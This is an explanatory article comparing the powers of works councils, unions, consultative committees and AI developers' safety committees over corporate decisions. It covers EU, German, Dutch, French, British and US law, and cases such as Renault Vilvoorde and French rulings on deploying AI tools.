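# Advisory employee bodies and corporate decisions: consultation, negotiation, and safety committees in AI developers

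## What is an advisory employee body?

An advisory body is a group that management consults before making a decision but whose agreement it does not need. Its members may be warehouse workers elected by their colleagues, engineers appointed by a chief executive, or outsiders invited for their knowledge. They read the papers, ask questions and give an opinion. In much of Europe, the law requires larger employers to consult staff representatives on matters such as job cuts and reorganisations. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have committees of their own specialists who review the risks of a new model before the company releases it to the public.

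The name of an employee body is a poor guide to its power, which depends on its rights. Many European countries, for example, have works councils, which employees elect at their workplace. According to worker-participation.eu, a research site linked to the European Trade Union Institute, Norwegian works councils in 2015 existed mainly to improve competitiveness, while Spanish ones could negotiate collective agreements.

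### The ladder of rights

Researchers have long ranked forms of employee participation by strength. *Mapping employee involvement and participation in institutional context* (2022), a review of the work of the employment scholar Mick Marchington, traces one ranking, the "escalator" of participation, to a project that the British Department of Employment funded in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, uses three levels in its 2013 guide to national talks between governments, employers and unions: exchange of information, consultation and negotiation. A ranking for companies needs two more levels, the power to block a decision and the power to share in making it, because some European laws give works councils these powers without making them unions.

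The weakest right such a body can have is the right to information. Management must tell the body about a planned decision and give it the relevant facts. A supermarket chain, for example, tells its staff representatives that it plans to open a store across town and shows them the sales forecast. Management does not have to discuss the plan with them. The ILO treats this as the most basic form of dialogue and the starting point for the others, which makes sense because people can hardly object usefully to a plan they have not seen.

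With a consultation right, the body may also give an opinion before the decision, and some laws entitle it to a reasoned reply. Suppose an insurer wants to move its call centre, and the representatives point out that the last bus from the new building leaves before the late shift ends. If management considers this and explains why the new building is still the better choice, it has met its duty to consult and may go ahead with the move. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which sets minimum rules for informing and consulting employees, defines consultation as an "exchange of views and establishment of dialogue" between employer and representatives. For decisions that would substantially change work organisation or contracts, the two sides must talk with a view to reaching agreement, but the directive does not require an agreement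 before the employer decides.

Consultation also appeals to both sides. The ILO makes this point about governments, and it applies to companies too. The decision-maker learns how others are likely to react and keeps its power, while those it consults can state their position without taking responsibility for the result. The ILO adds that consultation should not become negotiation unless everyone agrees to the change.

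A consent right is stronger, because the decision cannot take effect without the body's agreement or a ruling that replaces it. For example, a German company with more than twenty employees entitled to vote needs the works council's consent before it permanently transfers a storekeeper to a different job. The council may refuse only on grounds listed in the law. If it refuses, the employer can go ahead only if it persuades the labour court to approve the transfer instead. *Works Council*, Roth's encyclopedia entry on European law, reports that employers in the Netherlands can also ask a court for approval when a council refuses.

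Codetermination is joint decision by management and employee representatives, with an arbiter if they disagree. In a German bakery, for example, neither the owner nor the works council can set shift times alone. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers of members from each side and an independent chair. Under a consent right, the body can only accept or refuse management's proposal, whereas under codetermination the terms themselves are open, and the arbiter may choose a timetable that neither side proposed. The German Trade Union Confederation's *Co-determination at workplace level in Germany* (2022) applies the word to the rights of works councils. Roth does too, but he also uses it for employee participation on company boards. As a rung on the ladder, codetermination means joint decision on a particular matter, wherever it takes place.

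Collective bargaining ranks highest. An employer and a union negotiate a binding agreement, such as next year's pay for a hospital's nurses, and the union can usually threaten to strike. The ILO convention on collective bargaining covers negotiations over working conditions, terms of employment and relations between employers and workers' organisations. Normally neither side has to sign, so a union whose members will not strike may get less on shift times than a works council that can call in an arbiter.

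The ladder ranks rights over particular decisions, so one body can hold rights at several levels. A German employer need only notify the works council when it recruits a senior executive, but it must consult the council before every dismissal, get its consent to transfer a storekeeper, and agree shift times with it. The same council is therefore an advisory body on dismissals and a joint decision-maker on shift times.

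### Four questions about power

The answers to four questions show how much power an employee body has over a decision, whether the body is a works council in a factory or a committee of AI researchers.

1. **Who chooses its members?** Whoever appoints members can usually replace them. Employees who elect a German works council are better placed: the employer may not disband it, the DGB explains, and its members have special protection against dismissal.
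2. **Must management ask it before the decision?** The duty may come from a statute, from an agreement or from the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. Timing matters as much as the duty. Under the European Union directive, representatives must receive information early enough to study it and prepare. A manager who calls a meeting on the morning of the public announcement is informing the body, even if the agenda lists a consultation.
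3. **Can it delay the decision?** Lawyers use the term suspensive effect for the power of a procedure to stop management from carrying out a decision until the procedure has ended. Delay can be worth something even to a body that must lose in the end. A retailer that has to wait six weeks for an opinion on its Christmas opening hours may prefer to offer a compromise in the first week.
4. **What happens if it disagrees?** Perhaps nothing. Management may owe the body written reasons, or the dispute may go to the board, to a court or to an arbiter. In a union's case the members may strike.

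How a body's members are chosen does not determine how much power it has. Employees can elect a council that has no means of delaying a decision, and a chief executive can appoint a committee and promise not to proceed without its approval. The appointed committee would then have more power than many elected ones, for as long as the chief executive kept the promise.

### The main kinds of body

A works council represents all employees of a workplace or company, whether or not they belong to a union, and a statute normally sets out its rights. German employees can elect one in any establishment with at least five staff, while Roth puts the Belgian threshold at 100. According to Roth, employers across Europe pay for the council's resources, and members get time off from their ordinary work and protection against dismissal, but the council cannot call a strike.

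A joint consultative committee includes both managers and employee representatives. Belgium and Denmark have joint bodies instead of employee-only councils. Britain has a looser version, the information and consultation forum, which employees can require a business with 50 or more employees to set up. *Forming Effective Employee Information and Consultation* (Kougiannou, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2019) describes such bodies as one of the most common forms of representative participation in companies without a union.

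Workplace health and safety committees have a narrower job. They look at accidents, machinery, ventilation or heavy lifting, and they usually combine workers who do the job with managers who can pay for repairs. Some also include a company doctor or safety engineer alongside the elected members. These committees deal with the safety of people at work, while an AI developer's safety committee, despite the similar name, looks mainly at what a product could do to people outside the company.

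A union is a membership organisation that extends beyond one workplace. Each German union covers one or more industries, according to the DGB. A union is not an advisory body when it bargains, but it is included in this comparison because in many countries it also does the consultation work that a works council does elsewhere. In 2015, worker-participation.eu looked at Norway and the 28 countries then in the EU, and counted eight where workplace representation was essentially through unions and four where it was mainly through works councils.

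A staff safety committee at an AI developer consists of specialists in fields such as security, model testing and policy. They read the results of tests for dangerous abilities, judge whether the planned safeguards are enough and make a recommendation to the company's leaders, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. An outside expert council does similar work, but its members, who may be physicians, academics or former officials, have jobs elsewhere. They depend on the company for information but can resign without losing their livelihood.

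A board committee consists of directors, who have authority over management. It is advisory if it only reports to the full board, but not if the board has delegated power to it, because it can then give the chief executive instructions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions.

The usual answers to the four questions look like this, although national laws and company rules produce many exceptions.

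| Body | Who chooses its members? | Must management ask it first? | Can it delay? | What happens if it disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works council | All employees | Yes, on matters the law lists | On some matters | Management decides, or a court or arbiter does |
| Joint consultative committee | Management and employees, each for its own side | If law or agreement requires it | Rarely | Management decides |
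| Health and safety committee | Management and employees or their union | Often, on workplace hazards | Rarely by itself | Management decides, within safety law |
| Union | Its members | On matters open to bargaining | Yes, by withholding agreement or striking | Talks continue, or a dispute begins |
| Staff safety committee in an AI developer | Management | If company policy requires it | Only if company policy makes the release wait | Company leaders decide |
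| Outside expert council | Management or the board | Usually at the company's choice | Rarely | The company decides; members may resign |
| Board committee | The board | If its mandate requires it | If the board gave it that power | The committee or the full board decides |

### Representatives and appointed experts

A representative speaks for the employees who elect her. She can ask them what they want, and they can vote her out if she agrees to a night shift they oppose. Management appoints an expert for his knowledge, for instance to say whether a chemical is toxic, and a poll of the workforce would not make his answer more or less correct. He fails when his advice is wrong, whereas a representative can be right about the facts and still fail the people who elected her.

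Some arrangements combine employee representation with expertise. German companies with more than 100 permanent employees must have a finance committee, which discusses the company's economic affairs with the employer. The works council appoints the committee's members, who should have the technical knowledge for the task. Works councils can also call on outside specialists, and when a council has to assess the introduction of AI at work, the law treats an expert as necessary.

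An AI developer's safety committee is normally an expert body. Its members are employees, but their colleagues did not elect them and they have no mandate to speak for the staff. Its recommendation to go ahead with a release is therefore not evidence that the workforce agrees. For the same reason, we can learn little about representation by comparing the committee with a works council. The comparison is about power over decisions: whether management has to consult the body, whether it has to wait for an answer, and what it must do if it dislikes that answer. How members are appointed still affects this power, because a specialist who was not elected and lacks a works councillor's protection against dismissal takes a greater personal risk when she tells the chief executive to stop.

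### What a release decision is

A release decision settles whether, when and with what safeguards a company makes an AI model or feature available. The company may offer the model to a few testers first, keep it on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download, and limit the requests it will answer. Some of these choices are hard to undo, since a company cannot recall a model that strangers have already copied. Staff may want a say because those who tested the model often know its faults first, because they may fear that a launch date leaves too little time to correct them, and because they may not want to share responsibility for harm to the public. Ordinary consultation law covers these concerns poorly. The European Union directive requires consultation on employment and on substantial changes to work organisation or contracts, but only information on the general development of a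 company's activities. A new model for outside customers would usually seem to require only information, unless its release also changed the jobs of the people who built it.

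## What separates a right to be consulted from a right to negotiate?

The difference between a right to be consulted and a right to negotiate matters mostly when managers and employee representatives disagree. Under either right, managers may present a plan, representatives may criticise it, and the two sides may trade proposals over several meetings.

A right to be consulted and a right to negotiate differ in which terms apply while a dispute lasts and who can end it. Suppose a bus company wants its first drivers to start at half past four instead of five, and the drivers' representatives refuse. If the representatives have only a consultation right, the company listens, explains itself and changes the rota. Under codetermination, the drivers go on starting at five until the two sides agree or an arbiter sets the time. In collective bargaining there is usually no arbiter, but the drivers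 can strike.

Even so, some consultation procedures oblige both sides to seek agreement, and some negotiations end with the employer imposing its own terms.

### The European Union: a duty to seek agreement

The European Union's 2002 directive brings consultation close to negotiation on some subjects. It defines information as data that the employer gives representatives so that they can learn about a matter and examine it. In consultation, the representatives may form an opinion based on that data, meet managers at the level that fits the subject, and obtain a response with reasons. If a head office in Milan is deciding whether to merge two laboratories, meeting the manager of one laboratory is probably not enough.

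When the two sides discuss likely changes in employment, including measures to deal with a threat to jobs, they only have to exchange views. They must try to reach an agreement on major changes to work or contracts, including collective redundancies and transfers of a business to a new owner, which also have their own directives.

That duty governs how the employer behaves in the talks. An employer that arrives with a signed closure order and refuses to discuss anything else has not met it, while one that studies the representatives' alternative, works out its cost and rejects it for stated reasons probably has.

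The directive provides no arbiter and does not suspend the decision while the talks continue. Member states must make the duties enforceable, with sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but they choose the means. They also choose whether the rules cover companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20. In specific cases, they must excuse an employer from informing or consulting employees when doing so would seriously harm the business. For laboratory staff, whether the merger has to wait until the talks end therefore depends on national law.

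### Germany: joint decisions on shifts, talks on closures

A German works council has both kinds of right. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, as translated on the Federal Ministry of Justice's website, lists the matters that the employer and the council decide together, unless legislation or a collective agreement already settles them. These matters include daily working hours, overtime, leave schedules, bonus rates and technology that monitors employees.

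For example, an employer that wants to introduce Saturday shifts at a furniture factory puts the plan to the council, and the two must discuss it with "an earnest desire to reach agreement". If they fail, either can call in the conciliation committee. Both sides must agree on its independent chair, or the labour court appoints one. The chair abstains from the first vote. If that vote is a tie, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The committee's award then takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. Neither side can stall by staying away, because the committee can decide without the absent members. A side that thinks the committee has exceeded its powers has two weeks to go to the labour court.

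Until then, the employer cannot introduce Saturday shifts. According to Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany*, a law firm's guide for employers, the same rule covers overtime, which the council can block even when an employee volunteers for it. A new telephone system also needs the council's agreement if it has features that could monitor staff, whether or not the employer plans to use them. If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can obtain a court order to stop it. The employer pays for the conciliation, including the chair's fee, so the council can dispute a decision without money of its own.

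A works council cannot call a strike, so it relies on the conciliation committee. A strike favors the side that can hold out longer, while the committee must give due regard to the interests of both the business and the employees.

Restructurings follow different rules. Under sections 111 and 112, a company with more than twenty employees entitled to vote must consult the council about changes that could seriously disadvantage a large part of the staff, such as a closure, a relocation or an entirely new production process. The two sides then negotiate two documents. The reconciliation of interests settles whether, when and how the change will happen. The social plan compensates employees for their losses, usually through severance pay.

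The conciliation committee can only mediate on the reconciliation of interests. If the owner of the furniture factory still wants to close it on 1 March, the committee cannot forbid the closure or change the date. It can, however, impose the terms of the social plan. It must consider the employees' losses and their chances of finding other work, but it may not set a sum that endangers the company or the remaining jobs. Employees who refuse a reasonable job elsewhere in the company get nothing. The committee cannot impose a plan on a company in its first four years, unless that company was formed by restructuring an older one.

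So a German council can make a closure expensive but cannot prevent it. Its rights are strongest over daily working arrangements and weaker over whether the workplace stays open.

### The Netherlands: advice with a waiting period

Dutch law draws a similar line. In the English translation of the *Works Councils Act* from the Dutch Social and Economic Council (SER), article 25 contains a right of advice and article 27 a right of consent.

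An employer needs the works council's consent for rules that apply to all staff or a group of them, on subjects such as working hours, pay systems, appraisals, monitoring and the reporting of suspected abuses. Suppose a hospital wants to film its corridors to check on the cleaners, and the council refuses. A judge can override the refusal only if it is unreasonable or if the hospital has important organisational, economic or social reasons for its plan. If the hospital adopts the plan without the council's consent or a judge's permission, the council can invalidate the decision by objecting in writing within a month.

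Advice covers the large commercial decisions, including closures, takeovers, relocations, major investments and important new technology. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The employer submits the proposed decision in writing, at a time when the council can still significantly affect it. The employer has to give its reasons, the expected consequences for staff and the measures it plans in response.
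2. The two sides discuss the proposal in at least one meeting. If the company has supervisory directors, one or more of them must normally attend.
3. The council gives its advice. The Act sets no deadline for this, as L&E Global's *Brief Description of Employees’ and Employers’ Associations*, an overview by an alliance of employment law firms, points out.
4. The employer makes its decision and informs the council in writing. If it has not followed the advice, or has followed only part of it, it must explain why.
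5. If the decision departs from the advice, the employer waits one month before carrying it out, unless the council lets it start sooner. During that month the council may appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

The one-month wait is a clear example of suspensive effect, but an appeal does not automatically extend it. If the council wants the employer to wait for the judgment, it has to ask the Chamber for a provisional order, which the Chamber can issue without delay.

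The council must show that the employer, in weighing the interests involved, could not fairly have reached its decision. The judges do not consider whether they would have closed the factory themselves. De Clercq's *Employee participation in 2024*, a law firm's review of that year's rulings, describes a dispute at AH e-Commerce, the online business of a Dutch supermarket chain. The company wanted to hire groups of temporary workers, and the works council made its advice conditional on 25% of employees being permanent staff. The company rejected the condition and won the case because it had adequately explained its reasons.

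The Chamber ruled against the software company Micro Focus, holding that it could not reasonably have reached its decision. According to Ploum's *A look back at Dutch co-determination law in 2025*, also a law firm's review, the company had justified the decision by pointing to a global plan, without showing what the plan meant for the Dutch organisation. A Dutch employer may therefore reject the council's advice, but it needs reasons that deal with the business and staff concerned.

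If the council wins, the Chamber can order the employer to withdraw the decision and reverse its consequences, but it cannot take away rights that outsiders have already acquired. If the company has sold a warehouse, for example, the buyer keeps it, so a council has good reason to ask for a provisional order early.

### France and Great Britain: a deadline for the talks

In France, the Labour Code requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult the social and economic committee on the organisation, management and general running of the business. Employees elect the committee's members, and the employer chairs its meetings. Reforms in 2017 created the committee by merging the separate works councils and employee delegates recorded in the 2015 survey by worker-participation.eu.

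The French committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. If it gives none by then, its silence counts as a negative opinion. The employer must explain what it has done about the opinion and why, and may then proceed. Either a positive or a negative opinion completes the procedure, so unlike its Dutch counterpart, the French committee gains no extra time by disagreeing, and it cannot delay a decision by declining to answer.

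British law regulates consultation most closely when many employees are about to lose their jobs. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 applies when an employer proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one establishment within 90 days. The employer must consult the union it recognises or, if there is none, representatives the employees elect. They must discuss how to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their consequences, with a view to reaching agreement. The talks must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if the employer plans 100 or more redundancies. Northern Ireland has its own legislation.

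A British employer can dismiss staff without an agreement once it has consulted properly and the consultation period has ended. If the employer skipped the consultation, an employment tribunal can award the employees extra pay, but it cannot order the company to keep a site open. Union members can vote to strike against the redundancies, but that power comes from their union and the law on strikes. Representatives of a workforce without a union therefore have the same right to be consulted but much less bargaining power.

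### The United States: bargaining until impasse

American private-sector employees generally have no right to consultation through representatives unless a majority of them have chosen a union. Once they have, the National Labor Relations Act requires the employer and the union to meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms of employment. Each side must be willing to reach an agreement and must respond to the other's proposals, and the employer must give the union the information it needs to bargain. But the Act does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession.

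In this respect the duty resembles European consultation with a view to agreement, but it differs in what the employer may do while the talks continue. Suppose a warehouse company offers a 2% pay rise and the union wants 6%. The company generally may not change pay on its own until the two sides sign an agreement or reach an impasse, a deadlock in which more talks would be pointless.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, decides whether negotiations have reached an impasse, and an employer's announcement is not enough to establish one. The Board considers the bargaining history, whether both sides bargained in good faith, how long they talked, how important the disputed issue was, and whether both believed they were deadlocked. If the company changed the terms before an impasse, the Board can order it to restore the old ones and pay employees what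 they lost.

After a real impasse, the warehouse company can introduce the 2% rise it offered. It cannot introduce a 1% rise instead, because the union never had a chance to bargain over that figure. The impasse can also end if the union lowers its demand to 3%, and the company may then have to resume bargaining.

The union's remaining leverage is the strike. The threat is serious in a warehouse that ships fresh food, but weaker where the employer can easily find other workers, since American employers may permanently replace people who strike over pay. A union whose members cannot afford to strike may end up with the employer's last offer. The employer has still set the terms in that case, although the union has had more time and information than most consultative bodies get.

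### Closing a 200-person unit

An example shows how the systems compare. A travel company with 800 employees wants to close its telephone centre and dismiss the 200 people who work there. The company is solvent and follows the rules. The times below leave out notice periods in individual contracts and most dealings with public authorities.

In Germany, the company must consult the works council early. Hogan Lovells explains that the company has informed the council too late if every company body with a say has already approved the closure. Because the company has more than 300 employees, the council may bring in a consultant. The law sets no fixed period for the negotiations. If they fail, either side can take the dispute to the conciliation committee, perhaps after mediation by the Federal Employment Agency. The separate consultation on each dismissal gives the council a further week to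 object.

A council that insists on its procedural rights can cause long delays. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a company that wanted to move its Hamburg office to Frankfurt. The council members had been in office for three months and refused to negotiate until they had received training and a financial adviser. The company declared the talks had failed and asked the labour court to set up a conciliation committee. Months later the court sided with the council, and by then the company had lost almost a year.

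If the two sides never agree, the travel company decides whether to close the centre, and the conciliation committee decides how much the employees receive. Employees may also have seats on the supervisory board, which oversees management and often has to approve a closure. These seats do not give them a veto, because in a company of this size they hold only a third of the board. *Codetermination in Germany* (Fulton, 2020) explains that even where employees hold half the seats, the chair, who represents the shareholders, can normally break a tie.

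In the Netherlands, the company must ask its works council for advice, but the company decides unless the Enterprise Chamber finds that no employer could fairly have made the same decision. Suppose the council takes six weeks to study the plan, meet the directors and advise against it, and the directors take another week to decide and write down their reasons. The month of waiting then brings the total to more than eleven weeks. An appeal with a provisional order would add to that.

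Unlike a German council, the Dutch council cannot call on an arbiter to set compensation. In litigation over job cuts at Micro Focus, the works council argued that the company should have had a social plan, but Ploum's *Informing the works council during the consultation process* reports that it was not obliged to have one. The employer did adjust the dismissal terms at the council's request during the consultation.

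In France, when a company plans between 100 and 249 dismissals, the committee has up to three months to give its opinion. The company must also have a plan to limit the job losses and help those affected, which it can agree with unions that represent a majority of the workforce or write alone. The regional labour authority then has 15 days to check an agreed plan or 21 days to check one the company wrote alone, so the procedure can take almost four months without an agreement. The company may not dismiss anyone until the authority has examined the procedure and the help on offer and given its approval. The authority does not decide whether closing the centre makes business sense, which is left to the company.

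In Great Britain, the company must consult the recognised union or elected representatives, starting at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. If they do not reach an agreement, the company decides.

In the United States, if the centre has no union, the company does not have to consult anyone about the closure. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act does require an employer of this size to give 60 days' written notice. If there is a union, the company must bargain with it over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay. It usually does not have to bargain over the closure itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer may close part of its business for purely economic reasons without negotiating. The company makes the final decision, though the union may strike if its contract allows.

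In all five countries, the company can ultimately close the centre. German employees have the best chance of getting compensation, because an arbiter can set the amount. French and Dutch employees get more guaranteed time than British ones. An American union can bargain over wages but may have no say in whether its members keep their jobs.

### Why Dutch advice can delay a decision more than negotiation

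The Dutch works council has only an advisory role in the closure of the telephone centre. Yet it may delay the closure for longer than an American union with full bargaining rights, which can negotiate over severance pay while the company prepares to close the centre. British representatives are formally only consulted, though in practice they negotiate, and both sides know from the start that the employer can dismiss people after 45 days if the talks fail.

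The Dutch procedure gives the council time. The employer must obtain the council's advice before it decides, and the Act sets no deadline for that advice, so a council with reasonable questions can take some time to answer. The month of waiting begins only when the employer has announced its decision. A German council negotiating over a reconciliation of interests is less certain of a delay. Hogan Lovells notes that some German labour courts, depending on the region, will stop an employer that has not tried to reach an agreement. The Dutch month of waiting applies nationwide, without the council having to go to court.

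The appeal adds to this pressure because it puts the closure date in doubt. Figures published by the Dutch law firm Stibbe show that between 1980 and 2018, the Enterprise Chamber received an average of 65 petitions a year from councils and ruled on 13. Councils won 43% of the rulings. They withdrew 73% of their petitions, often, it seems, because they had filed within the one-month limit while still talking to the employer. The researchers behind the figures assume that many of these councils withdrew after getting what they wanted. That is plausible, but the withdrawals would also include any councils that gave up or ran out of arguments.

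The later numbers are less encouraging for councils. From 2019 to 2021 the Chamber received between 24 and 31 petitions a year and granted one each year, out of six to eight rulings. An employer can therefore usually expect to win if a case reaches a ruling. The figures do not prove that the judges have become stricter, because with so few cases, one more victory for a council would have doubled a year's success rate.

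Employers can improve their chances further by consulting in good time, providing enough information and answering the council's alternatives properly, according to Van Doorne's *An analysis of five years of Enterprise Chamber case law* (2025), which covers rulings from 2020 to 2024. If they do, the Chamber will review the decision only marginally. Van Doorne advises councils to consider whether an appeal is worthwhile, "possibly as a means of pressure".

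How much the delay is worth depends on the employer's plans. If the travel company's lease on the telephone centre runs out in eight weeks, an eleven-week wait could cost it more than a better severance offer. If the company began planning two years ahead, it can schedule the advice procedure and lose almost nothing.

### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions to each procedure. Germany and the Netherlands appear twice because their works councils have different rights on different subjects.

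| Procedure | Who chooses the members? | Must management ask first? | Can the body delay the decision? | What happens if it disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union minimum rules | National law or practice determines this | Yes, on employment and on major changes to work or contracts | Only if national law allows it | Management gives its reasons and decides |
| Germany: section 87 | All employees | Yes | Yes, until there is an agreement or an award | The conciliation committee decides |
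| Germany: closures | All employees | Yes | During the talks, if the local labour court will stop the employer | Management decides on the closure; the conciliation committee can set compensation |
| Netherlands: advice | All employees | Yes | Yes, until it has given its advice and for one month after a contrary decision; longer if a court orders it | Management decides; the council can appeal |
| Netherlands: consent | All employees | Yes | Yes, until it consents or a judge gives permission | A judge decides if the employer asks |
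| France: committee opinion | Employees, with the employer in the chair | Yes | Until it gives its opinion or the deadline passes | Management decides; in large redundancies the labour authority must approve the plan for staff |
| Great Britain: collective redundancies | The recognised union, or the employees if there is none | Yes | For at least 30 or 45 days, depending on the number of redundancies | Management decides |
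| United States: collective bargaining | Employees choose the union by majority | Yes, on pay, hours and other terms of employment | Yes, until there is an agreement or an impasse | Management may apply its last offer; the union may strike |

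## How can management bypass a body it must consult?

An employer that follows the consultation rules still makes the final decision. Some employers want to avoid the delay and the questions, so they consult too late, withhold figures, or break the law and pay the fine. Some of these methods are plainly illegal, while others exploit gaps in a statute or company agreement.

Much of the evidence comes from European works councils, which represent a multinational's employees across Europe. Employees can ask for one if the company has at least 1,000 staff in the European Union (EU), including at least 150 in each of two member states. The law requires management to inform and consult these councils on cross-border matters but not to get their consent, so they are useful for studying how a purely advisory body fares.

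The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2024) combines surveys, interviews and court cases on how the councils work. The Commission acknowledges that survey respondents may not be typical and may have described their experience inaccurately. Unions see serious obstacles, while employers' organisations see little to fix. The Commission's proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025), which revises the 2009 rules. Member states must write it into national law by 1 January 2028, and most of it applies from 2 January 2029.

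### Deciding first and consulting afterwards

Management can settle a plan in private, announce it and only then start consultation. Employee representatives may still win better terms, but they have little chance of changing a plan that the chief executive has already defended in public.

The best-known case is Renault's closure of its factory at Vilvoorde, near Brussels. On 27 February 1997 Louis Schweitzer, the head of the French carmaker, announced in a press release that the plant, which employed 3,100 people, would close by July and that the decision was irrevocable. Renault informed its works council ten minutes before the press, according to *The Renault-Vilvorde affair* (1997), an article by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. Eurofound's *The Renault case and the future of social Europe* reports that on 21 February, six days before the announcement, Renault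 told the Belgian prime minister of heavy losses and hinted that it might close Vilvoorde.

The unions argued that Renault could keep the factory open by cutting working hours by 10% across Europe. According to École de Paris du management's *The case of Renault Vilvoorde four years later* (2001), the board asked a consultant to study shorter hours only after Renault had announced the closure. The timing suggests that the company was not seeking advice.

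On 3 April a Brussels labour court ruled that Renault had broken the rules on information and consultation. The next day a court in Nanterre, near Paris, barred the company from going ahead with the closure until it had consulted its European works council (Eurofound, *EU continues to feel impact of Renault crisis*, 1997). Renault appealed and restarted the procedure. Its spokesman said, "Procedural issues do not change economic realities" (Eurofound, *Tribunal decision annuls Renault closure*, 1997). The French appeal court also ruled against the company, but the factory still closed.

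Renault agreed to a social plan for the workers, and only about a hundred of them ended up in the unemployment figures, according to The Low Countries (2024). The courts were not solely responsible for this outcome, because the workers had also stopped work for five weeks and 50,000 people had marched in Brussels. The affair also changed the law. Thompsons Solicitors' *Proposed Draft Directive for Informing and Consulting Employee in the European Community* traces the proposal for a general directive on consultation, which the EU adopted in 2002, to the closure.

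Members of European works councils say that management often consults them late. In a 2018 survey by the European Trade Union Institute, which the European Commission cites, only about 20% of consultations took place before management had finalised its decision. Another 44% took place after the decision was final but before management carried it out, and 19% while management was carrying it out. Almost 10% of members said that they heard only afterwards. In a 2023 study for the Commission by the consultancy ICF, 126 employee representatives reported problems with consultation, and 115 of them said it came too late. The ICF figure covers only people who already had a complaint, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Managers might also disagree about when a decision became final.

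The 2009 directive does not clearly require consultation before the decision. The revised version requires management to let employee representatives give their opinion before it adopts the decision, which should make a case like Renault's easier for employees to win. A board can still comply by postponing its formal vote until the works council has given its opinion, even if the directors agreed on the closure months ago. To prove the earlier agreement, the works council would need emails or minutes that it is unlikely to have.

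### Giving too little information, or marking it confidential

A works council cannot check whether a factory loses money if management shows it only the conclusion. If management shares the figures in confidence, council members can read them but cannot ask the people who run the machines whether the figures are right.

In the 2018 survey, over 39% of European works council members said management often refused information on confidentiality grounds, and about 34% disagreed. In the ICF study, 49% of the 90 employee representatives who answered a question on the subject said confidentiality limited or prevented meaningful consultation. The European Commission found few court cases on the issue.

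A French employer gave its works council documents in English without a full translation, shortly before the council had to give its opinion. In 2014 the Versailles Court of Appeal ordered the employer to pay €8,000 in damages and €5,000 in legal costs. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the damages may have been less than the price of a translation. But failing to consult is also a criminal offence in France, and a council's victory in a civil court can lead to a conviction.

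The European Parliament and Council have narrowed the grounds for secrecy in dealings with European works councils. Management may impose confidentiality only to protect a legitimate interest of the company, under objective criteria in national law. It may withhold information only if disclosure would seriously harm the company. It must give reasons in both cases, and works council members can challenge either decision in court. About half of the member states already had stricter limits than the 2009 directive required, so the change will matter most in the others. Even in those states, a works council that challenges the withholding of a document will have to argue about its importance without having read it.

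### Defining the matter as outside the body's remit

A body has rights only over certain subjects, so management can avoid consultation by describing a plan as something else. European works councils, for example, deal only with cross-border matters. The European Commission reports that 43% of employee representatives and 28% of managers in the ICF study said they had experienced problems with the definition of such matters. Some of these disputes are honest disagreements. Managers also complain that representatives bring local grievances to European meetings.

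The skin-care company Beiersdorf denied that a restructuring was a cross-border matter. A French court disagreed, because the company had announced in its own document that it would close plants in Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany and move their work to other European sites, as mind's *Court ruling in summary proceedings on precedence of European works council* reports.

An employer can also divide one plan into several. The tyre company Goodyear Dunlop launched several restructuring programmes at the same time and presented them separately. According to mind's *Goodyear Dunlop to stop restructuring of Amiens Nord site*, the Versailles Court of Appeal found that the programmes depended on each other and suspended the plan for the Amiens Nord factory until the company had finished consulting its European works council.

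The European Parliament and Council have widened the definition of a cross-border matter. It will include a measure in one country if workers in another can reasonably expect to be affected. For example, a company that closes a paint shop in Portugal and moves the work to its plant in Slovakia will find it hard to claim that the closure concerns only Portugal.

French employers have had similar arguments, but about using AI at work rather than releasing a model. French law requires employers to consult on the introduction of new technology. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes the first ruling in these cases. In January 2024 a company told its social and economic committee that it planned to deploy AI applications. The committee asked several times to be consulted, but the company replied that it only had to inform the committee. The committee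 sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the committee went back to court because the company had put the tools into use without waiting for the committee's opinion.

The company argued that it was only testing the tools. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre held that the pilot was a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation closed. The remedy was effective, but it came thirteen months after the committee first heard of the project.

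Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal, discusses whether a company should consult its employee committee before the trial of a tool or at the end, when there are results to discuss. Before the trial, the committee has little to base an opinion on, but by the end many employees may already depend on the tool.

Later rulings have differed on whether companies must consult their committees about AI tools. The journalists' union SNJ reports that managers at the publisher Infopro Digital claimed that generative AI was not a new technology. The court ordered the company to switch off the tools until it had finished the consultation, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day it failed to comply. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that a Paris court held in February 2026 that a company did not have to consult its committee about Microsoft's AI assistant,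 Copilot 365.

A lawsuit can lead a company to suspend a rollout even before the court rules. In September 2025, CS Group France called a meeting to inform its central committee about two new programs, but not to consult it. The committee sued in November, and the company suspended the rollout while it waited for the judgment (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026).

### Setting a deadline too short for a useful opinion

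The council in the Versailles case received untranslated documents and had little time to review them. Representatives who receive 300 pages on Thursday and must give their opinion on Monday can do little more than comment on the summary.

A deadline fixed by law gives some protection, but an employer can still let the time run out by answering questions slowly. A French committee can ask a judge to order the employer to provide missing information. The request does not suspend the deadline, but the judge may extend it if the committee has had particular difficulty getting the information.

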